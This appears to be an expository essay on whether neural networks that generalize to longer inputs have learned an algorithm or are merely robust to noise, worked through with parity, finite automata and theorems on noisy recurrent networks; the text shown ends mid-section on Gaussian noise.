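# Learned algorithms or robustness to training noise: explaining and testing length generalization in neural networks

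## What is the difference between learning an algorithm and being robust across the training data?

Length generalization is a neural network's ability to answer correctly on inputs longer than any in its training data. Many networks do this poorly, but a few do it so well that their success needs explaining. The clearest example is a very small network. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained networks to determine whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. The training strings had at most 10 symbols, but some of the trained networks were still correct on strings of 10,000.

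The network was not trained to handle longer strings. Training lowers the error on short strings, and a network that was right up to length 10 and wrong from length 11 onward would have scored just as well. As van Rossem and Saxe write, the network "is not penalized for breaking after a certain length". Memorizing the 2,046 strings of length 1 to 10 can't explain correct answers on strings of length 10,000 either.

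The obvious explanation for length generalization is that the network has learned the algorithm, a procedure that works at any length. The rival explanation is that training made the network tolerant of the variation and noise in its training data, and long strings happen to fall within that tolerance. The difference matters because, as van Rossem and Saxe point out in their lay summary, a network that merely replicates examples might behave unpredictably in a new setting.

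### Parity and a machine with two states

The parity task has a simple solution that never counts anything. Remember one thing, whether the number of ones so far is even or odd. On reading a 1, switch; on reading a 0, do nothing. Grosse, in *CSC321 Lecture 15*, a University of Toronto lecture, runs this procedure on a string that begins 0 1 0 1 1 0:

| Symbol read | (start) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
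|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | even | even | odd | odd | even | odd | odd |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

This procedure is a finite automaton, a machine with finitely many states, a starting state, a fixed transition for each state and symbol, and an output for each state. Here the states are even and odd, the symbols are 0 and 1, the starting state is even, and only the odd state outputs 1. A regular language is a set of strings that some finite automaton can recognize, so the strings with an odd number of ones form a regular language.

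The automaton for parity discards much of the information in its input. It can map the strings 1 and 010 to the same state without error because the correct answers after them will match whatever symbols come next. Two histories need separate states only if some continuation would require different answers. Parity therefore needs only two states, whether the string has three symbols or a billion.

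### What a recurrent network carries forward

A recurrent network also reads one symbol at a time. Between symbols it keeps a vector of numbers, the hidden state, and this vector is all that it retains of the string so far. Write x_t for the symbol at step t and h_t for the hidden state after that symbol. Then

h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t), y_t = g(h_t),

where f is the update rule and g turns the hidden state into an answer y_t. Training adjusts the weights, the numbers that fix f and g, so as to reduce the error on examples. The examples come from the training distribution, the probability distribution (including the range of lengths) that supplies training inputs. In the parity case it puts all its probability on strings of 10 symbols or fewer.

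The function f does not depend on the step number, so a recurrent network applies the same rule at step 9,000 as at step 3 and could work on strings of any length. It can still fail, because after 9,000 symbols the hidden state may have drifted to values that no training string produced, and f was never trained on those values.

Grosse shows how to build a parity network by hand that doesn't have this problem. The network carries one bit, its own previous output. One unit computes the AND of that bit and the new symbol, another computes the OR, and the output switches on when the OR is on and the AND is off ("exclusive or", or XOR). For each of the four combinations of carried bit and new symbol, if the carried bit was right before the symbol, it is right after it. So we can tell that the network is right at every length without running it on long strings.

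The same lecture describes an even simpler network, a single unit that adds each new input to a running total. When the inputs are zeros and ones, it counts the ones. With an output rule that rounds the total to the nearest whole number and reports whether it is odd or even, the network also solves parity, but by a rather different method.

### The two explanations, stated exactly

A hidden state is reachable if the network arrives at it by reading some finite string. According to the learned-algorithm explanation, the reachable hidden states fall into finitely many classes that behave like the states of the task's automaton. The initial hidden state is in the class for the automaton's starting state. Reading a symbol moves every hidden state in a class to the class given by the automaton's transition, and every hidden state in a class produces the output of the corresponding automaton state.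 The network is then correct at every length, by the same step-by-step induction as for the hand-built network.

There may be more than two classes. Van Rossem and Saxe extracted an automaton from a trained parity network, treating nearly identical hidden states as one state. The automaton had far more states than parity needs, but the extra states were redundant, and a standard procedure for merging equivalent states reduced it to the two-state automaton.

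A network is robust on the training distribution if its answers stay correct on inputs like those in training, up to the longest training length N, whenever a given kind of disturbance is no larger than some size ε. This robustness explains length generalization only if a string longer than N, say 10,000 symbols, affects the network like a disturbance of the same kind no larger than ε. That may be true of a particular network, but it doesn't follow from the definition of robustness and needs a separate argument.

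The explanations differ first in scope, since learning an algorithm concerns inputs of every length and robustness concerns only lengths up to N. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) makes a closely related distinction between two goals of learning. Statistical learning minimizes the expected loss, E[ℓ(Z, θ)], where ℓ measures the error of a model with weights θ on an example Z from the training distribution. Exact learning minimizes the worst loss over all inputs. A string of length 11 has probability zero in the parity training distribution, so an error on it adds nothing to the expected loss, but it does count toward the worst-case loss. Robustness requires more than a low average loss, because it also requires a margin for error, but it still applies only to lengths up to N.

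The margin helps the counter only a little. If noise changes the total by at most 0.04 at every step, the total is off by at most 0.4 after 10 steps. Rounding removes that error, so the counter is robust up to length 10. Without noise, and with exact arithmetic, it is also correct at every length. Both explanations are true of the counter, so they don't exclude each other.

If the total is capped at 10, as it would be in a unit that saturates, the counter behaves the same on strings of up to 10 symbols and tolerates the same noise. But a string with eleven ones also gives a total of 10, so the capped counter outputs "even" when the answer is odd. It has therefore not learned parity, even though it is robust across its training data.

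The failure is also easy to miss, because only one of the 2,048 strings of length 11, the string of all ones, gives a wrong answer. At length 20, a quarter of the strings do. On very long random strings, the total is nearly always at the cap, so the answer is nearly always "even" and accuracy settles at 50%, which is chance.

Trained networks can fail in a similar way. *RNN Generalization to Omega-Regular Languages* (2025), a study of patterns over infinite strings, reports perfect or near-perfect generalization on 92.6% of tasks.

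In the two tasks that went badly, the networks had fitted the training distribution without learning the language. Both were perfect on strings somewhat longer than those in training, but their accuracy then dropped sharply to 50%, one from about length 300 and the other from about length 345.

Random tests can miss rare failures too. *Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) gives the example of the Neural GPU, a 2015 network that handled random binary arithmetic at 100 times its training length. Later tests found failures on sums with long carries and on symmetric inputs.

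The plain counter and the capped one are an instance of a theorem in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (He and Wu, 2026). He and Wu call any quantity that keeps taking new values as inputs grow, such as a position or a count, a "coordinate". They prove that if a learner's answers depend on a coordinate, then for every training size N there is another learner that behaves identically in every situation the training inputs produce but differently on some longer input. Their example from philosophy is Saul Kripke's "quus", an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. A child who has only added numbers below 57 has no evidence against quus.

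More can be guaranteed for a learner that depends only on the current symbol and a state from a fixed finite set. He and Wu prove that there is some finite size such that if this kind of learner is correct on all inputs up to that size, it is correct on every input its memory can hold. The guarantee extends from short examples to every length because the set of states is finite, and it doesn't depend on tolerance of noise.

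The two properties can still support each other. If the OR unit in the hand-built network switches on above 0.5 and the AND unit above 1.5, any error smaller than 0.5 in the carried bit disappears at the next step, so errors never add up. In the plain counter, errors add up, and disturbances of 0.04 can make it fail at the thirteenth symbol. Both networks pass the same robustness test on strings of length 10.

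### Four places where noise can enter

"Robust to noise" is a vague description unless it specifies where the noise is. In *Navigating Noise*, Ferianc, Bohdal and colleagues (2023) classify the noise that experimenters inject during training by its location, and distinguish it from errors already in the data. For parity, the relevant locations are the input symbols, the labels, the hidden state and the weights.

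Noise can flip an input symbol or change its value slightly. Flipping a 1 to a 0 changes the string's parity, and no network can recover the original answer because the corrupted string is also a valid input. If a 1 arrives as 0.93 instead, a network can treat it as a 1. In *State-Denoised Recurrent Neural Networks*, Mozer, Kazakov and Lindsey (2018) tested these small errors on 10-symbol parity strings, shifting values by up to 0.1 in either direction.

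Label noise means wrong answers in the training set. Robustness to it is a property of the training procedure, which finds the right rule despite some bad examples. A trained network receives no labels when it processes a string of 10,000 symbols.

State noise is a disturbance e_t added to the hidden state during the computation, so that h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t) + e_t. The next update starts from the disturbed state, so the error may shrink, persist or grow. In parity, one slip from "even" to "odd" makes every later answer wrong until another slip reverses it. Mozer and colleagues worked on suppressing internal noise that comes from weights not yet suited to the task, which they stress is "neither input noise nor label noise". In *Noisy Recurrent Neural Networks*, Lim, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2021) instead inject noise into hidden states deliberately, which in their analysis favours more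 stable dynamics.

Weight noise changes f, so the same error recurs at every step and accumulates, whereas random errors in the state partly cancel. For example, a counter that adds 1.01 for each 1 it reads gives the right answer for up to 49 ones but a wrong answer at 51.

Tolerance of noise in one place is poor evidence of tolerance in another. Ferianc and colleagues report earlier findings that networks trained on one type of image noise could beat humans on that type without improving on others. For length generalization, the state-noise version of the robustness explanation probably deserves the most attention, since the hidden state is the only connection between the first symbol and the ten-thousandth. A network's tolerance of bad labels doesn't support that version, because label noise is a different kind of noise.

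### Right answers and the right mechanism

Two systems can agree in their outputs and arrive at them differently. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* makes the distinction in terms of interventions:

 an algorithm has an output in normal operation, and it has another when someone forces one of its internal values to be something else. This 2025 paper uses the forced values to compare a network with a proposed algorithm.

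In the parity task, the comparison could work as follows. A network reads 10, which would leave the automaton in the state "odd", and we save the network's hidden state. Separately, the network reads 11, which would leave the automaton in "even". We then replace its hidden state with the saved one and feed it one more 1. If the hidden state plays the role of the automaton's state, the answer must be 0, because a 1 takes "odd" to "even". Without the swap, the right answer would be 1, because the string 111 has three ones.

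*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) builds a general account of implementation on this idea. On this account, a system implements an algorithm if there is a translation from the system's states to the algorithm's that still holds under interventions. Intervening on the system and then translating the result must give the same outcome as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm. Earlier accounts required only a mapping under which the system's transitions emulate the algorithm's. Many philosophers came to see this requirement as too lax because of a series of "triviality arguments".

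For parity, though, a recurrent network that gives the right output on every string must also implement the automaton. We can sort its reachable hidden states into "odd" and "even" by the answer they give. A 1 must move every odd state to an even one and every even state to an odd one, and a 0 must leave the class unchanged, or the network would get some string wrong. These are the automaton's transitions, and they still hold if we swap one reachable hidden state for another. The distinction between correct outputs and the right mechanism matters because nobody can test every string. Testing up to length 10,000 shows only that the network is correct at those lengths, and usually only on a sample of strings at each. The capped counter passes any such test if its cap is high enough.

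Real counters have caps. A counter that stores its total in standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic would pass every test at length 10,000, but it gets stuck at 16,777,216, where adding 1 no longer changes the number.

Saying that a network "has learned the algorithm" therefore means that its hidden states change according to the task's rule and would continue to do so on strings nobody has tried. This claim about mechanism does not specify the exact wiring. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, the update that parity requires at each step. They searched the network exhaustively for explanations and found that many different subcircuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. Both of the candidate algorithms they tried also matched the network perfectly under interventions.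 If learning an algorithm required a unique internal circuit, this network would not qualify, even though it computes XOR without error. The two-state description of parity is coarser than a circuit and leaves open how the network carries out each switch.

Even the coarse claim is hard to prove about a trained network. Papazov and colleagues extracted discrete controllers from networks trained on arithmetic and proved that the controllers carry out the target algorithms exactly. They had to add assumptions about stability to extend the proof to the networks themselves, and they support those assumptions with experiments.

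## What can robustness to noisy inputs, labels and weights explain?

Robustness explains one kind of generalization. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, proved that if a learner does about equally well on similar examples, its error on new examples from the training distribution will be close to its error on the training examples. The theorem doesn't cover strings longer than any in training, because they come from outside that distribution.

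The definition behind the theorem starts by dividing the set of all possible examples into K cells, before anyone looks at the training data. Call the training set s. A learning procedure is (K, ε(s))-robust if the trained model's loss on any training example differs by at most ε(s) from its loss on any other example in the same cell. Suppose that losses lie between 0 and M, and that the n training examples are independent draws from one distribution μ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

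|L_test − L_train| ≤ ε(s) + M √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

L_train is the average loss on the training set, L_test is the expected loss on a new example drawn from the same μ, and δ is the accepted risk that the training set is unrepresentative and the bound fails. The term ε(s) accounts for differences in loss within a cell. The square-root term accounts for the mismatch between the share of training examples in each cell and the cell's true probability, so it shrinks with more data and grows with more cells.

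This result is useful in many applications, and *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds*, a 2022 paper that builds on it, lists uses from support vector machines to facial recognition. For parity, however, a learner can satisfy the definition without any real robustness. Suppose we give each of the 2,046 strings of length 1 to 10 its own cell and put all longer strings into one more. Every learner is then robust with ε(s) = 0, because no training example shares a cell with a different string. With M = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million training examples, the bound on the gap is about 0.053. This bound is the same for a lookup table and the hand-built parity network, although only the network works at length 11.

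Choosing other cells doesn't help. Suppose we put all strings with an even number of ones into one cell, whatever their length, and all strings with an odd number into another. If ε(s) were zero for these cells, a network with no training errors would be right at every length. But ε(s) is zero only if the network does as well on long strings as on short ones, which is what we wanted to explain.

Xu and Mannor also prove that a weaker form of robustness is both necessary and sufficient for generalization. They define generalization as the gap between training and test error vanishing as the training set grows, with test examples still drawn from μ. In this sense, their result supports a defender of the robustness explanation who says that anything that generalizes must be robust. The original, stronger condition isn't necessary even in this sense. *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*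 (2024) points out that a model that generalizes well may come from a learning procedure that is not robust.

### Parity and flipped bits

The theorem doesn't rule out that some other kind of input robustness explains length generalization. Robustness to flipped symbols can't explain it for parity, because flipping any one symbol changes the correct output.

Suppose each of n bits flips independently with probability p. Write the parity as +1 for even and −1 for odd, so that each flip multiplies it by −1. One bit then contributes a factor of −1 with probability p and +1 with probability 1 − p, which averages to 1 − 2p. The bits are independent, so the average factor for the whole string is (1 − 2p)^n. This average is also the probability that the answer survives minus the probability that it changes. The two probabilities add up to 1, so

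P(answer survives) = ½(1 + (1 − 2p)^n).

For n = 10 and p = 0.05, this value is 0.67. For n = 100, it is 0.50001, so the old answer is almost no better than chance. Even at p = 0.01, the value falls from 0.91 at n = 10 to 0.57 at n = 100.

The majority function outputs whether most of the bits in a string are ones. Flipping one given bit in a random 101-bit string changes the majority about 8% of the time, but it always changes the parity, so no function is more sensitive than parity. So if a network's answers on 100-symbol strings usually stay the same when each symbol has a 5% chance of being flipped, the network is not computing parity.

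A network can compute parity and also tolerate small shifts in symbol values, but a string of 10,000 exact zeros and ones contains no such shifts to correct, and it isn't a slightly shifted version of any short string.

The sensitivity of parity also makes it hard to learn. In 2022, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, in *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, proved a bound that supported an earlier conjecture linking noise to generalization error. Their measure is noise stability,

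Stab_δ[f] = E[f(X) f(Y)],

where X is a uniformly random string of n bits, Y is a copy of X in which each bit has flipped with probability δ (a different δ from Xu and Mannor's), and f takes the values +1 and −1. For parity, by the calculation above, it equals (1 − 2δ)^n. Their theorem concerns a fully connected network that starts from random weights and learns by a noisy form of gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce the error. It gives

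generalization error ≥ ½ − C · Stab_δ[f]^(1/4),

where C grows with the size of the network and the number of training steps, and an error of ½ means that the network has learned nothing. The theorem adds n irrelevant bits to the input, since otherwise someone could simply write the parity function into the starting weights.

With δ = 0.2, the stability factor for parity is 0.28 at n = 10 and about 0.000003 at n = 100. At length 10, the bound doesn't rule out learning once C exceeds 1.8, but at length 100, C would have to be above 170,000 before the network could learn anything. This result concerns how hard training is when training and test strings have the same length, so it doesn't explain why a recurrent network trained on short strings keeps working on longer ones. If anything, it makes that success more striking, because at length 10,000 the recurrent network computes a function that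 a fully connected network of any practical size could not have learned from examples of that length.

Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to a change of length. Abbe and colleagues held one input bit at 1 throughout training and let it vary in testing. The target function used three of its bits to select a window of other bits and output the majority value in that window. Two of the three architectures mostly ignored the frozen bit, and their error closely matched the bit's influence, which is the probability that flipping it changes the right answer. In parity every bit has an influence of 1, so a network that ignores a single bit is wrong on half of all strings. A fully connected network with 20 input slots, trained on strings that fill only 10 of them, would probably fail in the same way. A recurrent network avoids this failure because it has no separate slot for each position,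 which is unrelated to noise.

*Trapped by Simplicity* (Peters, Deng and colleagues, 2026) trained networks on strings with randomly flipped bits, with labels computed from the original strings, and tested them on clean strings. For parity, the best guess is still the parity of the corrupted string, because the flips change the answer less than half the time. The noise therefore leaves the target function unchanged but makes the labels weaker evidence for it. With strings of n = 10 bits and a flip probability of p = 0.05, about a third of the labels disagree with the strings the network sees. This is an instance of "learning parity with noise", a famously intractable problem.

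In the parity experiments, the answer depended on only 4 of 20 bits. Many runs failed, but transformers, the architecture behind large language models, succeeded more often than LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network.

Parity is unusual in this respect. Peters and colleagues also sampled 3,200 random functions that each depended on a handful of bits. For most of these, the best predictor from noisy inputs was less sensitive than the true function. Transformers came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy strings, and because they had adapted to the noise so well, they typically failed to reproduce the true function on clean strings.

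The transformers may have learned the substitute in those cases because the true rule predicted the training data less well. To test this, Peters and colleagues constructed a function for which the true rule and a simpler substitute predict noisy data almost equally well. The transformers still learned the substitute. Adding a term to the training loss that rewarded sensitivity allowed them to find the true rule, but only when the strength of the reward was in a narrow range. All of these experiments used fixed lengths, so they are evidence about robustness and rules rather than about length.

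Pressure towards robustness can also help a network find a sensitive rule. In *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), an extra training term that rewarded stable outputs sped up "grokking", a sudden drop in validation loss after a long period without progress. The tasks were modular addition and a noisy parity task in which only a few bits matter. On the parity task, the transformer's stability naturally fell during training until it matched that of the target function. A preference for stability may shorten the search, even though a network that computes parity correctly can be no more stable than parity itself.

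### Wrong labels

Neural networks can be surprisingly robust to wrong labels. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained two-layer networks on addition modulo 113, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by 113. They trained on half of the 12,769 possible pairs, with up to 80% of the training labels replaced by random wrong answers, and tested on other pairs with correct labels.

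Large networks memorized the wrong labels along with the right ones, and at 80% noise they did poorly on new pairs. Liu and Lu suspected that the networks had still learned addition but that the memorized errors were hiding it.

A network can add modulo 113 by using waves, and an exact solution of this kind was already known for a closely related network. Each neuron has one weight for every possible value of a, one for every value of b and one for every possible answer. In the exact solution, these three lists of weights trace cosine waves of the same frequency, and the offset (phase) of the answer wave is the sum of the other two phases. Liu and Lu split each trained neuron's weights into frequencies, kept the strongest frequency in the answer weights and the same frequency in the other two lists, and deleted the rest. The filtered network had near-perfect test accuracy even when 80% of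 the training labels were wrong. A second network, built from the deleted parts, still reproduced many of the wrong labels but did poorly on new pairs.

The trained weights seem to have contained the rule, although extracting it took a filter that depends on knowing what kind of solution to expect, as Liu and Lu acknowledge. When they instead selected whole neurons by general measures of importance, accuracy improved much less. The filter imposes waves on a network that may not have had them, so it might have supplied the rule itself. But it doesn't set the phases, and in the trained networks these approximately satisfied the required sum, although less closely as the label noise increased. The networks also kept or improved their test accuracy when Liu and Lu replaced the activation function after training with the one from the exact solution.

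Filtering also helped a transformer, but less. Keeping only the 20 strongest frequencies in its output layer raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and lowered the share of wrong labels it reproduced from 100% to 36.8%.

The 80% figure is less surprising given that about 1,280 training labels were still right and all agreed with one rule. The wrong labels were spread over 112 alternatives, so for any given sum the right answer had a 20% share and each wrong answer about 0.7%. Parity has only two labels, so a wrong label is always the opposite one. A network trained on parity with 80% of its labels wrong would probably learn the reverse of parity.

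This experiment shows that a network can both learn a rule and fit noise, and that wrong answers don't prove the rule is missing. However, the experiment doesn't vary length. The training and test pairs come from a random split of one fixed table, and the network has exactly 113 inputs for a and 113 for b, so it can't accept a longer sum.

### Errors in the weights

Robustness to errors in the weights more plausibly favours algorithms, because it concerns the mechanism itself. In *Simple versus Short*, Murfet (2024) argued that Bayesian learning favours programs that correct their own errors, even over programs of the same length that fit the data equally well. Murfet and Troiani (2025) formalised the argument in *Programs as Singularities*.

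A Bayesian learner starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and, as data come in, shifts probability towards those that predict the data well. After n examples, the probability in a small neighbourhood of a solution w* is roughly proportional to

exp(−n L_n(w*)) · n^(−λ),

where L_n(w*) is the average loss of w* on the data and λ is its learning coefficient. If two solutions fit equally well, the first factor is the same for both, and with enough data the one with the smaller λ gets more of the probability.

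The coefficient λ is lower when a solution has more nearly perfect weights around it. For example, a model might have a single weight w, with the solution at w = 0. If the loss rises as w², it stays below 0.0001 for weights up to 0.01 away, and λ is ½. If the loss rises only as w⁴, it stays below 0.0001 for weights up to 0.1 away, and λ is ¼. The range of nearly perfect weights is ten times as wide around the flatter solution, so that solution gets more probability. In this sense, λ already measures robustness to errors in the weights.

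Murfet's example replaces the network with a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that runs any program written on its tape. Suppose the machine misreads one particular symbol of the program with a small probability w. The errors are independent, so the machine may read the symbol correctly at one step and incorrectly at the next. Setting w = 0 gives the exact program, and the learner can now also choose slightly noisy versions of every program.

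If one misreading can spoil the answer, the probability of a wrong answer is roughly proportional to w. In Murfet and Troiani's model, which smooths the output probabilities slightly, the excess loss scales as the square of this probability, so it scales as w² and λ = ½. If the program can recover from any single misreading, a wrong answer requires at least two. Its probability is then at most of order w², the loss is at most of order w⁴, and λ is at most ¼. With 10,000 examples and all else equal, lowering λ by ¼ multiplies the program's probability by about 10,000^(1/4), or 10.

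For a program with many places where errors can occur, the bound is

λ_J ≤ d_J / (2(C + 1)).

J is a chosen set of possible errors, d_J is the number of errors in that set, and C is the number of misreadings that the program can correct in one run, on every input in the data. λ_J is the learning coefficient when only errors in J can happen. (Murfet's original post had a looser bound for a single symbol, 1/(C + 2).)

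The set J limits which errors can occur. Without this limit, no program could correct every error, because an error in the last step leaves no time for a correction. An obvious way to add error correction is to run a program three times and take a majority vote, but the voting instructions can be misread too. Whether adding error correction lowers the learning coefficient depends on which errors the model allows, and Murfet and Troiani don't claim that it does in general.

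The correction also has to work on every input. One of their examples is a machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A, tested on the six strings of one or two letters made from A and B. They allowed errors in just one entry of its program. No single misreading changed the answer on the string A, but one did on BA, and that alone kept the coefficient at ½.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to neural networks, because they use gradient descent rather than Bayesian learning. Nobody has proved that gradient descent has the same preference, and Murfet says it isn't known whether neural network training favours error correction at all. He suggests looking at "backup heads" in transformers, which are components that take over when others fail.

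Even a perfect Bayesian learner would not necessarily choose a program that works at every length. For Murfet and Troiani, a program is a solution if it gives the right answers on a finite set of inputs within a fixed number of steps. If the data stop at length 10, a parity program that works only up to length 10 is a solution. If that program corrects errors, it could have a lower coefficient than one that works at every length but doesn't correct errors. So the argument supports a preference for error correction rather than generality.

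Weights can also be linked to algorithms more indirectly. According to Murfet, each symbol that the program uses adds at most ½ to the coefficient, and a symbol that it never uses adds nothing. The two-state rule for parity needs far fewer symbols than a table of 2,046 answers, so the upper bound on its coefficient is much lower. This is a decent reason to expect a rule rather than a lookup table, but a weaker reason to expect, say, a plain counter rather than a capped one, which needs only a few more symbols.

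The plain counter also shows that robustness to weight errors on short strings can provide little robustness on long ones. On strings of up to 10 symbols, it makes no mistakes as long as the amount it adds for each 1 is between 0.95 and 1.05. On strings of up to 10,000 symbols, that amount has to be between 0.99995 and 1.00005, a range one thousandth as wide. By contrast, the thresholds in the hand-built parity network can each move by anything less than 0.5 without causing an error at either length.

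## When does a noise-tolerant internal state amount to an algorithm?

The robustness explanation is strongest for state noise. If a network still answers correctly on every string when its hidden state is slightly disturbed at every step, its hidden states must work like the states of a finite automaton. A network that does this for parity has learned the parity algorithm. A network with a single unit illustrates this.

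### Parity with one unit

The unit holds a number s, which is positive when the number of ones so far is even and negative when it is odd. It starts at s = 1. On reading a symbol x, it changes to

s' = tanh(2(1 − 2x)s) + e,

where e is the state noise at that step. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function common in neural networks, and its values lie between −1 and 1. If x is 0, then 1 − 2x is 1 and s keeps its sign. If x is 1, then 1 − 2x is −1 and the sign switches.

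Without noise, the size of s settles at about 0.96. Noise does harm when it pushes s towards zero, because the answer is wrong once s crosses zero. Suppose s has the right sign and a size of at least 0.44 before an update. Since tanh(0.88) is about 0.706, the update alone gives s a size of at least 0.706. A disturbance of up to 0.266 then leaves s with the right sign and a size of at least 0.44, so the same argument applies to every later symbol. The network therefore stays correct indefinitely, even if an adversary picks the worst disturbance within this limit at every step.

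The points with s ≥ 0.44 and the points with s ≤ −0.44 form two trapping regions, meaning that each symbol moves every point in either region to the correct next region, even after bounded noise. The boundary is set at 0.44 because a boundary at a tolerates noise up to tanh(2a) − a, which is largest when a is about 0.44. If the disturbance is 0.3 and always pushes towards zero, the network is right for 11 symbols and wrong at the 12th, so a test on strings of length 10 would miss the failure.

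The tolerance depends on the number 2 in the update. Other weights in its place give these limits:

| Weight | Largest disturbance the network tolerates forever |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 1.1 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.266 |
| 5 | 0.606 |
| 10 | 0.767 |

At a weight of 1, s shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer, and no trapping regions exist.

Larger networks show the same effect. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks*, showed how to build any finite automaton into a network of sigmoid units, with one number, H, setting the strength of the weights. They built a network from a random 100-state automaton and ran it on 1,000 random strings of 1,000 symbols each. The network did poorly when H was small and made no errors when H was above 6.3. They also proved that, for any finite automaton, some finite H keeps the states stable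 on strings of every length.

### From one step to every length

The argument for the single unit works for any finite automaton. Give each state q of the automaton a region X_q of hidden states, so that no two regions overlap, and write δ(q, x) for the state that follows q on symbol x. As in the definition of a learned algorithm, the initial hidden state must lie in the region of the starting state, and the output must be right everywhere in each region. The condition on updates now includes noise: for every state q, every symbol x, every hidden state h in X_q and every disturbance e no larger than ε,

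f(h, x) + e lies in the region of δ(q, x).

*DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, a section of an online text on discrete-time recurrent networks, uses essentially these conditions, without the noise term, to define a network that behaves as a finite-state machine.

The proof uses the same induction as the one for the hand-built parity network. If the hidden state is in the right region after t symbols, the condition on updates puts it in the right region after t + 1, so the output is correct at every length. In the one-unit network, symmetry reduces the four transitions of parity to a single inequality.

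Trapping regions also keep the robustness explanation from being circular. The claim that a network tolerates noise on every string includes the claim that it is correct on every string when there is no noise, so it cannot explain length generalization. The claim that a network has a trapping region is about single updates, and correctness at every length follows from it. This claim must hold at every point in the region, including points that no training string ever produced.

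Training can lead to such regions. In *Exact Solutions and Topological Phase Transitions to Boolean Logic in Minimal RNNs*, Anselmi (2026) trained tanh networks with as few as two hidden units to add binary numbers digit by digit, which requires remembering whether to carry a 1. The training set was all 256 sums of two numbers of up to four binary digits, and later as few as 16 sums. For a simplified version of the trained weights, Anselmi proved that the hidden states stay in separate closed regions and that each update sends a region into the interior of the next one. This simplified adder is therefore correct at any length. It also tolerates a little noise, because the updated states stay clear of the region's edge.

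### Casey's theorem

The induction shows that trapping regions lead to correct answers. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation, with Application to Recurrent Neural Networks*, proved a result in the opposite direction, that a network performing a finite-state computation must organize its hidden states to mimic the smallest automaton for the task. According to *DTRNN based on sigmoid units*, the theorem requires a network that does this robustly to have separate closed sets of hidden states for the automaton's states. Each set must have a nonempty interior, so it contains at least one point with room for error in every direction.

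Suppose a network answers correctly on every string despite any noise of size up to ε in its hidden state. When an update would take the hidden state to a point p, noise can move it anywhere in the ball of radius ε around p. The network must answer correctly on every continuation of the string from each of these points, so they all behave like the same automaton state. Two different states of the smallest automaton require different answers after some continuation, so the balls around points that represent them can't overlap.

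Only so many balls fit into a bounded space. A single tanh unit gives values between −1 and 1, which noise can stretch to a range of width 2 + 2ε. Each automaton state needs an interval of width 2ε, so the unit can hold at most

1/ε + 1

states (leaving aside a starting state to which the automaton never returns). With ε = 0.01 the limit is 101 states. Parity needs two, so no single tanh unit can store it under disturbances larger than 1. The limits in the table approach 1 as the weight grows, so the one-unit network is close to the best possible design when its weight is large.

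Noise tolerance makes the number of states finite, but the number can still be enormous in a network of ordinary size. With k units and noise of up to ε in each, the limit is (1/ε + 1)^k states, which is about 7 × 10²⁰ for 20 units and ε = 0.1.

This reasoning suggests a stronger claim, that a noisy network of finite dimension can't perform any computation beyond a finite automaton's. Casey's 1996 article stated this as a corollary, but the proof was faulty. In *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*, Casey (1998) explained that the corollary had relied on the proof of the main theorem, which was more general than the theorem as stated. The stated theorem was about networks that perform finite-state computations, so it couldn't rule out networks that do something else. Casey restated the theorem in the generality the corollary needed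 and gave a corrected proof, so the corollary stands.

### Random noise and occasional errors

Casey assumes that the noise never exceeds a fixed size and that the network is never wrong. Maass and Orponen (1998), in *On the effect of analog noise in discrete-time analog computations*, relaxed both conditions. Their noise is random, and the network may make errors, but it must accept each string in the language with probability at least ½ + ρ and each string outside it with probability at most ½ − ρ. The margin ρ can be small, but it must be the same for strings of every length. They proved that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces such systems to the power of finite automata, so they can recognize only regular languages.

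The theorem applies only if the space of hidden states is bounded and the noise spreads out rather than jumping between a few exact values. *On Probabilistic Analog Automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2018) generalizes the theorem and gives a short version of the proof.

With random noise, a string leads to a probability distribution over hidden states instead of a single hidden state. The distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any one set of hidden states. If the network must accept one string and reject another, the distributions they lead to must be at least 2ρ apart.

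Suppose the distributions for two strings u and v are less than 2ρ apart. Reading the same additional symbols can't increase the distance, because both distributions pass through the same updates and the same kind of noise. So the network must classify the two extended strings the same way, whatever symbols are added, and an automaton can use one state for both u and v.

The last step is to show that finitely many states are enough. Noise blurs each distribution, and in a bounded space only finitely many blurred distributions can differ from one another by 2ρ or more. The strings therefore fall into finitely many groups, which makes the language regular. The argument fails without noise because each string then leads to a single point, and two different points count as a distance of 1 apart however close together they are.

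Maass and Orponen also proved a partial converse. If the noise never exceeds some small size, networks of this kind can recognize every regular language. For example, the one-unit network recognizes parity when the noise never exceeds 0.266. Under small bounded noise, these networks can therefore recognize exactly the languages that finite automata can.

### Why Gaussian noise erases parity

The noise must be bounded. Gaussian noise is usually small but can be arbitrarily large, so it will eventually push any hidden state out of its region.

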